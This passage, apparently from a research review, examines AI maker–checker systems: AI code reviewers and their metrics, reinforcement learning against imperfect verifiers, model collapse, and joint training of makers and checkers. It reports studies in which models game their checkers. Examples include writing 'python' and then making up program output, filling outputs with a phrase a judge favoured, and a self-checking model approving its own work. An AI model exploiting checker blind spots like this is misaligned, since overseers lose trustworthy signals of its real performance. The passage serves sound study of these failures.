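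The ranker is likely to reject some valid comments because, in the version Atlassian describes, it reads the text of the comment and not the code. It can learn which sorts of comment developers usually act on, but it cannot check whether a particular comment is true. An unusual warning about a real bug may score badly because it resembles earlier warnings that developers ignored. The ranker kept its success rate when Atlassian replaced the model that drafts the comments, which fits the idea that it responds to the type of comment.

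The ranker also limits its own future training data. When Atlassian extended the reviewer from a few code repositories to all of them, the share of comments acted on fell from about 40% to 33%. Retraining on the larger set of reactions brought it back to about 40%. But nobody can react to a comment the ranker hides, so unless the company posts some low-scoring comments anyway, each new version is trained mainly on comments that an earlier version let through.

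Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also found that pull requests with comments from the tool had 35.6% fewer human comments, an average of 2.87 instead of 4.45. Their median time to merge was 14.35 hours instead of 20.73. A similar drop in human comments followed when the company introduced the tool widely. The tool may have already raised what the humans would have said, or the humans may have looked less closely. Both explanations fit these figures.

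One offline test comes closer to measuring recall. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ran the reviewer on 1,468 past pull requests that had substantial human comments. The tool matched at least one human comment in place and meaning on only 7% of them. This isn't a rate of missed bugs, because many human comments concern style or design and the tool may find problems that people overlook. Still, it shows that a reviewer can nearly match humans on the share of comments acted on while missing most of what humans notice.

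### Recall against what?

Some teams publish their reviewer's recall, but the figure may not include silent errors. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) evaluates the code reviewer from the company OpenHands. It defines recall as the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the reviewer rather than a human. If both the reviewer and the human miss a bug, there is no suggestion to adopt, so the bug doesn't lower recall. The paper also counts a pull request as perfectly precise when the reviewer makes no suggestions, so a reviewer that never commented would get a perfect score for precision.

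A better test uses bugs that are already known. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs with recorded fixes from open-source Python projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They then gave 174 of those pull requests to AI reviewers and counted how many of the known bugs each reviewer found. Separately, language models judged how many of the reviewers' comments were useful.

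Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best reviewers found about a third. Two of these found almost the same share, 33.0% and 33.7%, but their rates of useful comments differed by 17 percentage points. So a reviewer's rate of useful comments is a poor guide to how many bugs it misses.

The test is hard because whoever reviewed these pull requests let the bugs through before the projects merged them. Pereira and colleagues also count only one known bug per pull request, so a reviewer that reports a different real bug gets credit for a useful comment but not for a detection. Even so, a team most needs its checker to catch bugs that got past an earlier review.

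### Learning from what human reviewers catch

Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, learns its rules partly from human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. These comments give it examples of silent errors, which Atlassian's ranker doesn't get.

Human reviewers make it possible to penalize the checker for some of the errors it misses, which lowers the threshold. If they find a share $h$ of the errors that the checker passes, and it loses $m$ points for each one found, the average penalty for a miss is $hm$. With $c = 3$, $m = 6$ and humans finding a quarter of the missed errors, the threshold is 0.55, compared with 0.75 with no penalty and 0.30 if every miss were penalized. For a kind of error that human reviewers also overlook, $h$ is zero and the threshold stays at 0.75. This calculation is only an analogy for Bugbot, which turns the comments into written instructions rather than points, but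 the same limit applies.

Cursor's figures don't yet show how well this works. Zhao reports that developers were resolving 52% of the bugs Bugbot identified when it left its test phase in July 2025, and that the figure later reached 78%. That improvement came before Cursor introduced the learned rules. The company achieved it by testing changes to Bugbot and releasing those that raised the resolution rate, which could easily have favoured versions that reported fewer bugs. But Zhao says that Bugbot was finding more bugs at the same time, which is evidence against this.

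Zhao treats the unresolved reports as false positives, but developers don't always mark a comment as resolved when they accept it. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 discussions of AI agents' unresolved comments and found that developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

The supply of human corrections may also shrink as AI reviewers become more common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers at a large software company. Of those asked how their reviewing had changed since AI-written code arrived, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In interviews, developers who trusted AI review to remove many defects said they could concentrate on the larger questions with less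 worry. This division of labour is sensible if the AI reviewer does catch the small defects, but fewer people are now looking for any it has learned to pass.

### When fewer flags fix more errors

A flag is useful only if somebody acts on it, which strengthens the case for a checker that raises fewer flags. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers on GitHub often ignored valid comments from AI reviewers. Valid human comments led to a code change 60% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% for valid AI comments, depending on the tool.

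The number of errors that a reviewer gets fixed is therefore

$$\text{errors fixed} = \text{errors made} \times \text{recall} \times \text{share of correct flags acted on}$$

If a reviewer flags every error but only 19.2% of its correct flags lead to a change, 19.2% of the errors get fixed. A reviewer that finds only a third of the errors, but whose correct flags are acted on as often as a human's, gets 20% fixed. In case B, where the checker raises fewer flags and its recall drops from 70% to 40%, the team would fix as many errors as before if people became 1.75 times as likely to act on a correct flag.

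Noise is also a serious problem for existing tools. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares several reviewers on a benchmark with 1,505 reference comments. Two configurations of Claude Code had the highest recall, 23–29%, but only 7–8% of their comments matched a reference comment. A developer would have to read about 13 comments to find one match. More than a quarter of the comments from OpenAI's Codex matched, but its recall was only 5%. The paper's own system had a recall of 12–20%, and 25–38% of its comments matched.

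Trębacz and colleagues defend OpenAI's decision to accept "modestly reduced recall" in return for fewer false alarms. They argue that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer, and that a flag is worth raising only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let $S$ be the cost that catching a real error saves, $V$ the cost of having a person check the flag, and $F$ the further damage from a false alarm. Their formula then implies a threshold of

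$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

If $V$ is 1 and $F$ is 2, a bug that would do 10 units of harm deserves a flag when it is at least 25% likely. For a bug that would do 100 units of harm, 3% is enough. Flagging by this rule is better than aiming for a high share of upheld flags, because the rule includes the value of catching the error. If a team trains on verdicts and gives every upheld flag the same reward, its checker will pass an unlikely but disastrous bug as readily as an equally unlikely typo.

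A better reviewer can also reduce noise without giving up recall. Pereira and colleagues found that asking a model to criticise and revise its own review raised both the share of known bugs it found and the share of its comments that were useful, for all four models they tested. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes giving the company's reviewer the code and review discussion from similar past work. Comments per review fell from 2.28 to 2.11, but the share acted on rose from 31.9% to 41.9%, so the number acted on per review rose 21%, from 0.73 to 0.88. The comparison may overstate the benefit, because the reviewer gets this history only where sufficiently similar past work exists. In a smaller offline test, recall measured against human comments rose from 7.3% to 9.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

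Any team with a deployed reviewer can do that simple calculation. If the share of comments acted on rises but the number acted on per review falls, the reviewer may be withholding useful comments, or the maker may be making fewer mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix. This evidence comes from outside the reviews and supports the view that their reviewer reduces the errors that reach users, but they give no figures for it.

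The argument for fewer flags is weaker where a person must settle every dispute. A developer can ignore a comment on a pull request, but if a bank holds a payment until someone rules on the flag, nobody can ignore it. False alarms there take up working time, but a correct flag still leads to a correction if the adjudicator judges it properly, so lower recall means more errors go through.

A checker that has learned to flag less will give more work a clean review. If people then examine that work less carefully, they will miss errors they would have found without the checker. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

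## What does a maker learn from work that the checker has passed?

A team that trusts clean reviews may also train its maker on them. The team can reward the maker whenever the checker passes its work, or add passed work to the examples the maker learns to imitate. Both methods avoid the expense of human labor, but they also treat a silent error as a success. The effects are easiest to see when the checker stays fixed and only the maker learns.

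### Approval as a reward

Many teams use a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The maker attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns 1 if the checker passes it and 0 if the checker flags it. Training then compares each attempt with the others:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

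Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the maker learns nothing from that task.

Suppose the checker errs at random. With recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$, correct work earns $1-f$ on average and wrong work earns $1-r$. The difference is $J = r - f$, which statisticians call Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the maker's chance $p$ of getting a task wrong changes during training:

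$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything except $J$ is positive, so errors die out if $J$ is above zero, stay level if it is zero and take over if it is below zero. For the hypothetical team's original checker, $J$ is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. For the quiet checker in case B it is only 0.39, so the maker also learns more slowly from a checker that objects less.

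Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this kind of tolerance on short Python problems. They reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. If each group is reversed with probability $p < 1/2$, the average learning signal shrinks to $1-2p$ of its normal strength but keeps its direction. With 20% of groups reversed, the trained model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on clean results, although the uncertainty allows a loss of almost three points. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

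Random errors still reduce how much a model learns, because real training stops after a fixed number of steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports results from Rad and colleagues. Their model solved 20.8% of problems after clean training. With $J$ at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most checking errors were false alarms and 14.6% when most were missed errors.

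### When the checker always misses the same thing

A checker's blind spots, unlike its random errors, don't average out over many attempts. Suppose again that 700 of the team's 1,000 errors are of a kind the checker always recognises and 300 are of a kind it never does. The overall $J$ of 0.65 doesn't show how differently training affects the two kinds. On tasks where the maker is prone to the first kind, $J$ is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and training removes the errors quickly. On tasks where it is prone to the second, $J$ is 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. The wrong answer always passes and the right one is occasionally flagged by mistake, so training slowly makes the error more common.

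Human verdicts help somewhat. If the maker gets full reward whenever an adjudicator overrules a flag, correct work always earns 1, and $J$ for the second kind of error rises from −0.05 to 0. Training then stops encouraging those errors but doesn't remove them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how a checker's patterned errors affect training. They used long sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a perfect checker exists for them. This let the researchers add faults to the checker one at a time and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step, then used a correct checker to test them on new sums.

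| Fault added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
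| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly under the same sampling settings. OLMo's 80.0% was still 13.5 points behind clean training when the run ended, so "delay" understates the shortfall.

Systematic false alarms did little damage because a maker can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused language-detection errors. Both models then kept learning arithmetic.

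The plateaus occurred because, by about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses passed nearly every answer. All attempts at a sum then earned the same reward, so learning stalled while many answers were still slightly wrong.

The two keywords led to different results because of the habits that came with them. A model that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a program and then made up its output, since it had no way to run the code. For the sum above it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$:

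$$C(t) = \text{average true advantage of the answers that contain } t$$

The true advantage is the one a perfect checker would give. In runs with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, frequent phrases led to collapse when $C(t)$ was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative $C(t)$ tended to die out before they did any harm. The same fault can therefore ruin one maker and leave another unharmed. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the checker were sound.

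A checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how much it will harm training. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only on one side of the correct answer. The new checker passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because the reward pushed all their errors in one direction.

Checkers outside such controlled tests also have exploitable faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with a typical opening phrase. After the maker was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". They also cite a checker whose recall fell from 68% to 17% as the models it checked became stronger. If its false alarm rate were 5% throughout, $J$ would drop from 0.63 to 0.12 without any change in the checker.

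### How much true checking prevents collapse

Egashira and colleagues then alternated the faulty checker with the perfect one. When they used the perfect checker once every ten steps, learning that had plateaued was only delayed. For "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker every second step.

In most cases the models kept the trigger anyway and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Every answer then passed the faulty checker, so from that point the models learned only from training steps graded by the perfect checker.

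If people supplied those perfect checks, they would have to make 12,800 judgements over the 500 steps to cover one step in ten, and 64,000 to cover one in two. Verdicts on disputes can't replace these checks, because the perfect checker also graded the wrong answers that the faulty checker would have passed without a dispute.

### Blind spots that the maker doesn't exploit

A persistent blind spot in the checker need not make the maker worse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 Python tasks. One was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. After 400 steps, the version trained on the weaker original tests had collected 8.37 points more reward. On new tasks, where both versions were graded with the larger test set, it scored only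 0.20 points lower (90% interval from 0.42 higher to 0.74 lower).

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests. The share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. So training with the weak tests left the model's existing errors uncorrected but didn't add new ones, much as in case C, where the maker drops only the errors its checker catches.

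This is good evidence against the fear that every blind spot grows, but it comes from short training runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. There was also little room for a difference, since even the stronger tests improved the model by less than three points. A team watching only the model's reward would still have been misled, because the extra 8.37 points of reward brought no measurable gain in ability.

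Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found more harm when the checker's errors matched the maker's. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key that contained the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with a clean key when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Training on the fully wrong key was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. When given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer than it had before training. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a "confirmation bias loop" in which the model earns reward for mistakes it was already inclined to make.

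This resembles a comparison design in which the checker's answer serves as the key and both agents tend to make the same mistake. Without adjudication, the shared mistake would earn 1 and the right answer 0, so training would mislead the maker. If disputes are adjudicated, a right answer from the maker opens one, the adjudicator sides with the maker, and the right answer earns 1 as well. Training would then be uninformative rather than misleading, which is better, but it still wouldn't penalise the shared mistake.

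Gupta and Joshi conclude from findings like these that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The evidence is strongest for mathematics and for Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed.

### Learning from copies of copies

The other way to use passed work is to train the maker to imitate it. If this goes on for several rounds, each version learns partly from the previous version's output. Repeated training on model output can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy.

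A normal distribution is enough to show why. Suppose a workshop's bills for a standard repair average \$170, with a standard deviation of \$10. A simple model estimates the average and the variance from 100 real bills and then generates 100 artificial ones. The next model learns only from those, and so on. Each model measures the spread around the average of its own sample. That average lies closer to the sample than the true average does, so the estimated variance comes out slightly too small. With $n$ bills per round, its expected value after $k$ rounds is

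$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

With 100 bills, 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500. Unusual bills disappear first. The average also drifts, because every round adds sampling error and nothing corrects it. Eventually the models produce the same bill over and over, at a price typically about \$10 from the true average.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. Much of the later research is about how far real data can prevent it.

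Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that small language models got steadily worse at predicting children's stories when each round's output replaced the previous training data. When the output was added to the original stories and all earlier output, the models stayed as good or improved. They also proved that, for a linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while accumulating it keeps the total error to at most $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first model's error, because round $i$ adds an error proportional to $1/i^2$.

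Keeping the real data limits the damage but doesn't always remove it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models still slowly got worse and stopped generating details such as glasses. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that some loss generally persists unless the share of artificial data shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible, since an error can stay bounded and still be larger than with real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that collecting new real data in every round prevents collapse if that data gets enough weight. Verdicts look like a source of new real data, but they come only from cases the checker disputed.

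### What a filter changes

A maker–checker team would train only on the work that the checker passed. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what such a filter does over many rounds.

The repair bills can illustrate their simplest case. Suppose the model already has the right standard deviation, \$10, and relearns only the average. It starts from four real bills, which happen to average \$165. In each round it generates a very large number of bills, the checker passes those between \$160 and \$190, and the model learns the average of what passed.

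| Round | Model's average | Distance from the true \$170 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | \$165.0 | \$5.0 |
| 1 | \$169.9 | \$0.1 |
| 2 | \$172.2 | \$2.2 |
| 3 | \$173.5 | \$3.5 |
| Many | \$175.0 | \$5.0 |

The model's estimate improves at first because the checker's range contains information that the four bills didn't supply. But further rounds move the estimate to \$175, the middle of the range, where it is as wrong as it was at the start. A team that stopped after one round would see only the improvement.

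Yi and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression, where a model learns a list of $p$ coefficients $\theta$. Their checker accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the prediction of its own coefficients, $\theta_c$. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's coefficients and the checker's after $k$ rounds. One more round of retraining then gives

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

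where $\rho$ is a constant below 1, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data and $n_k$ is the number of accepted examples per direction in that round. The first term cuts the remaining distance by a fixed proportion each time. The second is sampling noise and vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model then converges to $\theta_c$, whatever the truth is. A stricter checker changes only how fast it gets there.

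The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear with normally distributed noise, that the checker's rule never changes, and that the true coefficients lie within the region the checker treats as plausible. It also assumes that each round discards all earlier data, including the real examples, and that the accepted examples cover every direction equally. The theorem doesn't cover a team that keeps its real data or trains its checker.

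The range also needs both an upper and a lower bound. If the checker objected only to bills above \$190 and never to low ones, each round would remove the highest bills and lower the average a little. Yi and colleagues prove that the average would then drift downwards without limit. A checker that looks for only one kind of fault, such as missing code but never unnecessary code, might cause a similar drift in a maker's work.

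### Filtered images

Yi and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real examples. The checker was a second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the checker kept the 10% of generated images for each digit that looked most real, and the generator trained on those.

The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones; lower scores are better. The best filtered generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality got much worse. However, the best checker had learned from 60,000 real images, so the generator indirectly benefited from far more than 500 real images. Checkers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest checkers the images eventually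 got worse.

A second measure reflects how well the generator accounts for real digits it hasn't seen, and lower is again better. It improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. Meanwhile the images kept looking sharper. Yi and colleagues explain that their checker favours realistic appearance and rejects too many of the digits that are hard to generate. The generator therefore got better at what the checker selected for but worse in other respects. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) similarly shows in theory that repeated training on selected output alone maximises the selector's score, while the variation in that score vanishes.

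### What the verdicts add

These experiments discard rejected output, but a maker–checker system sends it to a person, who can restore good work and repair bad work. This brings in information from outside both agents and can remove the bias in the bills example. The filter raised the average because it rejected more genuine bills below \$160 than above \$190. If people replace every rejected bill with a genuine one from outside the checker's range, the model's average goes from \$165.0 to \$166.7, then \$167.8, and settles at the true \$170.

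A team with adjudicators therefore does better than the theorem predicts when the checker rejects good work. But the verdicts add nothing when the checker passes bad work, because nobody replaces the bad examples it accepts.

The hypothetical team's case illustrates both effects. We assume that each new maker imitates its training data exactly, and that the checker catches all 700 errors of one kind and none of the 300 of the other, and wrongly flags a random 5% of correct work. The team can train on passed work alone, or also include the disputed work after people have restored or repaired it.

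| Round of retraining | Disputes, passed work only | Silent errors, passed work only | Disputes, with verdicts | Silent errors, with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,150 | 300 | 1,150 | 300 |
| 1 | 483 | 339 | 485 | 300 |
| 10 | 474 | 527 | 485 | 300 |
| 20 | 457 | 851 | 485 | 300 |

Training on passed work alone makes silent errors more common because each round discards some correct work and none of the silent errors. Including the verdicts stops that growth, but the original 300 errors remain. The two methods produce nearly the same number of disputes, so the adjudicators couldn't tell from their workload which one was making silent errors more common.

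A real maker doesn't copy its data exactly, and this could help the team. If a repaired payment teaches it to verify the currency before sending money, it may also stop making some currency mistakes that the checker never catches. This happens only if the errors the checker catches and the ones it misses have a common cause.

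## What happens when maker and checker are trained together?

If the checker never changes, the maker can win more approval only by changing its work, either by improving it or by exploiting the checker's blind spots. When training changes both agents, approval can also rise because the checker has become easier to satisfy.

The problem is plainest when a single model plays both roles. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to task $x$, and let $R_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that the same model, acting as checker, gives that answer. If training pushes up the average score, each small change to the weights works in two ways:

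$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta R_\theta = \sum_y R_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta + \sum_y \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta$$

The first sum on the right makes well-scored answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers the model already gives. With a fixed checker, the second sum is zero.

Using two separate models avoids the second effect as long as nothing rewards the checker for approving the maker's work. A team can reintroduce it without noticing, for example by rewarding both agents when a task ends without a dispute, or by trying several versions of the pair and keeping the one with the shortest queue.

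### A model that approves its own work

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's small model Command R7B as both maker and checker. Its task was to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions. Command R7B wrote a response, answered the checklist about its own response, and earned more reward the more often it answered yes.

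The researchers measured the model's actual performance with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a simple program can check. The model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, while the reward it gave itself went up. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". The checker approves almost every item, so bad responses get the same reward as good ones and the maker has no signal to learn from.

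They give two causes. One is the second sum in the formula above, since the same weights produce both the response and its score. The other is that a model tends to be overconfident about the responses it is most likely to write, so its judgement is worst on the responses it judges most often.

| Checker during training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, still learning | 400 | 55.1% |
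| The initial model, fixed | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed | 200 | 82.4% |

The third row helps to separate the two causes. The initial model, used as a fixed checker, was too weak to teach the maker anything but did no harm; the damage occurred when the checker was trained too.

One safeguard was to have the model answer each checklist question eight times instead of once, which made the reward less noisy. The model also trained as a checker on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses where its votes had been clear enough to serve as labels. Finally, a penalty discouraged stray yes votes on responses that had failed the checklist as a whole. At five times the best strength tested, this penalty lowered the score from 75.6% to 74.8% in a simpler version of the set-up.

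Only one of these safeguards, the labelled examples, brought in information from outside the model. Adjudicated disputes would be a poor substitute, because the best examples for correcting an over-lenient checker are bad responses it passed, which never reach an adjudicator. It is also unclear how long the safeguards keep working, because the runs that used them lasted only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed.

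### The consensus trap

Training can also reward agreement instead of correctness when a model has no separate checker. In one common method, the model attempts a problem many times, and training treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards every attempt that reached it. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, studied this process on mathematics problems with a small Qwen model. About 95% of the rewards were right at first, but this fell to about 80% as training went on. The majority answer was right on about 70% of problems throughout.

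The rewards can be more accurate than the majority answers because a wrong majority answer still produces some correct rewards. Suppose the answer to a problem is 12. Of ten attempts, four give 15 and the other six each give a different wrong answer. Training wrongly rewards the four but rightly gives nothing to the six, so 60% of the rewards are correct. Training then makes 15 more common. Once all ten attempts give 15, every reward is wrong and every attempt earns the same, so learning stops and the mistake becomes permanent. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap.

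To address this, they trained a verifier alongside the maker, again with one model in both roles and no answer key. The model attempts each problem 32 times. As verifier, it then checks up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and the problem stays in the training data only if more than half of the solutions it checks pass. This can catch a common mistake because the verifier examines the reasoning instead of just counting answers.

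The verifier also learns from the votes. It earns a reward for calling the majority answer correct and the rarest answer incorrect. Training uses equal numbers of each, so a verifier that approved everything would earn only half of these rewards. This discourages the verifier from learning to approve every answer.

| Model | Majority vote alone | With trained verifier, first answer | With trained verifier, after revision |
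|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

These are averages over four benchmarks. In the last column, the model could revise an answer that its own verifier had rejected. With the trained verifier, more than 90% of rewards stayed correct throughout, and the share of accepted majority answers that were correct rose from 75% to 88%. When Pan and colleagues stopped the verifier from learning, most of the gain disappeared. On a set of competition problems, 64.6% of the smallest model's first answers were correct, compared with 69.0% when the verifier kept learning.

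This is the best evidence that a maker and a checker can improve each other without outside labels. The improvement depends on the majority answer usually being right, as it was for about 70% of the problems at the start. The verifier also remained weak. The share of wrong answers it caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. When a wrong majority answer gets past the filter, training rewards the maker for giving it and the verifier for approving it.

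### A checker that rejects everything

Joint training can also fail in the other direction. Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an earlier method in which a model checks and then revises its answers. The verifier learned to call almost every solution wrong. It recognised almost 100% of the wrong answers but almost none of the right ones, and final-answer accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. The model's first answers then got much worse too, because the same weights produced both the answers and the checks.

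Pan and colleagues blame the failure on the mix of training examples. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to look alike, while wrong ones vary a lot, so the verifier saw much more variety in the solutions it should reject. Training on equal numbers of each, with a different algorithm, prevented the failure.

A version of the model that couldn't reason at length before judging soon stopped checking answers. Within 100 training steps, its responses shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost none, leaving little more than a verdict of right or wrong.

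In a maker–checker team, a checker that rejected everything would be wasteful, but people would notice quickly because the adjudicator's queue would fill up within hours. A checker that approves everything is harder to notice because it empties the queue, which is the result the people running the system hoped for.

### Separate models that learn the same mistakes

Keeping the two roles in separate models doesn't guarantee independent judgement. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which one agent, the writer, creates questions and answers from source documents, and a second agent, the solver, learns from them. The solver attempts each new question five times. The writer's reward is highest when exactly one attempt matches the writer's answer, and zero when all or none do. This reward is meant to produce questions at the edge of the solver's ability.

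After training, Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare the saved answers with the source documents, and counted how often the writer and the solver had agreed on a wrong answer. With a model of 4 billion weights, the rate rose from 0.4% of comparisons in the first round to 6.1% in the third. With 9 billion weights, it rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. Over the same period, a wrong answer key less often caused the solver to lose credit for a right answer. Some disagreements had turned into shared mistakes, and the internal reward rose.

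The researchers then replayed the same 3,000 questions and answers and changed only who attempted them:

| Who attempts the questions | Same wrong answer, 4B model | Same wrong answer, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| The usual solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A separate solver, trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| A separate solver, trained on a random part of the questions | 5.0% | 6.2% |
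| A separate solver, trained only on other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Using a separate model helped very little if it had learned from the same answers. Splitting the questions at random also did little, because questions from the same document often share its errors. In live training, scoring each document's questions with a solver that had never learned from that document cut the shared errors to 3.0% and 3.7%.

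The original system's average score on seven search benchmarks still rose by 1.6 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. With the better-separated solvers, the gains were 10.4 and 10.3 points. So the solver improved despite the shared mistakes, but the original system missed most of the available improvement.

Here the errors spread through model-written answers. Careful human verdicts would prevent this for disputed work, but errors could spread this way again if a team also trained both agents on undisputed work as though someone had confirmed it.

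Researchers met a version of this problem before language models became common. In 2018, Han and colleagues introduced co-teaching, a method for training two neural networks together on data with many wrong labels. Each network picks the examples whose labels best fit its current predictions, assuming those labels are probably right, and the other network trains on them. Yu and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the two networks gradually converge, after which neither can correct the other. They instead updated the networks only on examples where their predictions differed, which kept the networks different for longer.

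This result is weaker support for training on disputes than it seems, because the set-ups differ in an important way. Yu and colleagues started with a label for every example, even if some were wrong, and used disagreement to choose which examples to train on. A maker-checker team has no human label for the work on which its agents agree. Yu and colleagues also wanted to preserve disagreement, while training on verdicts is usually meant to end it.

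### Rewards for agreement

One experiment seems to contradict all this. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) rewarded five debating agents for agreeing with each other, and the agents' accuracy rose sharply.

Tang and colleagues scored ordinary debates from 0 to 1 for how divided and fragile their outcomes were. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the average score was 0.67 when the group got the answer wrong and 0.09 when it got the answer right. This pattern led them to train the agents with rewards for keeping the same answer from round to round, agreeing with the others, and reaching a firm final result. A fourth reward depended on whether the group's final answer was correct.

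| Accuracy with five agents | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| All four rewards | 92.3% | 88.7% | 91.5% |
| Without the reward for agreeing with others | 88.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

Rewarding agreement therefore added about three to four points. But Tang and colleagues never tested the agents without the reward for correct answers, which is the test a worried team would most want to see.

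A little arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose agreement has a weight of 1 in the reward and correctness a weight of $\lambda$. A change in behaviour that raises agreement by $A$ and lowers accuracy by $C$ increases the total reward if

$$A > \lambda C$$

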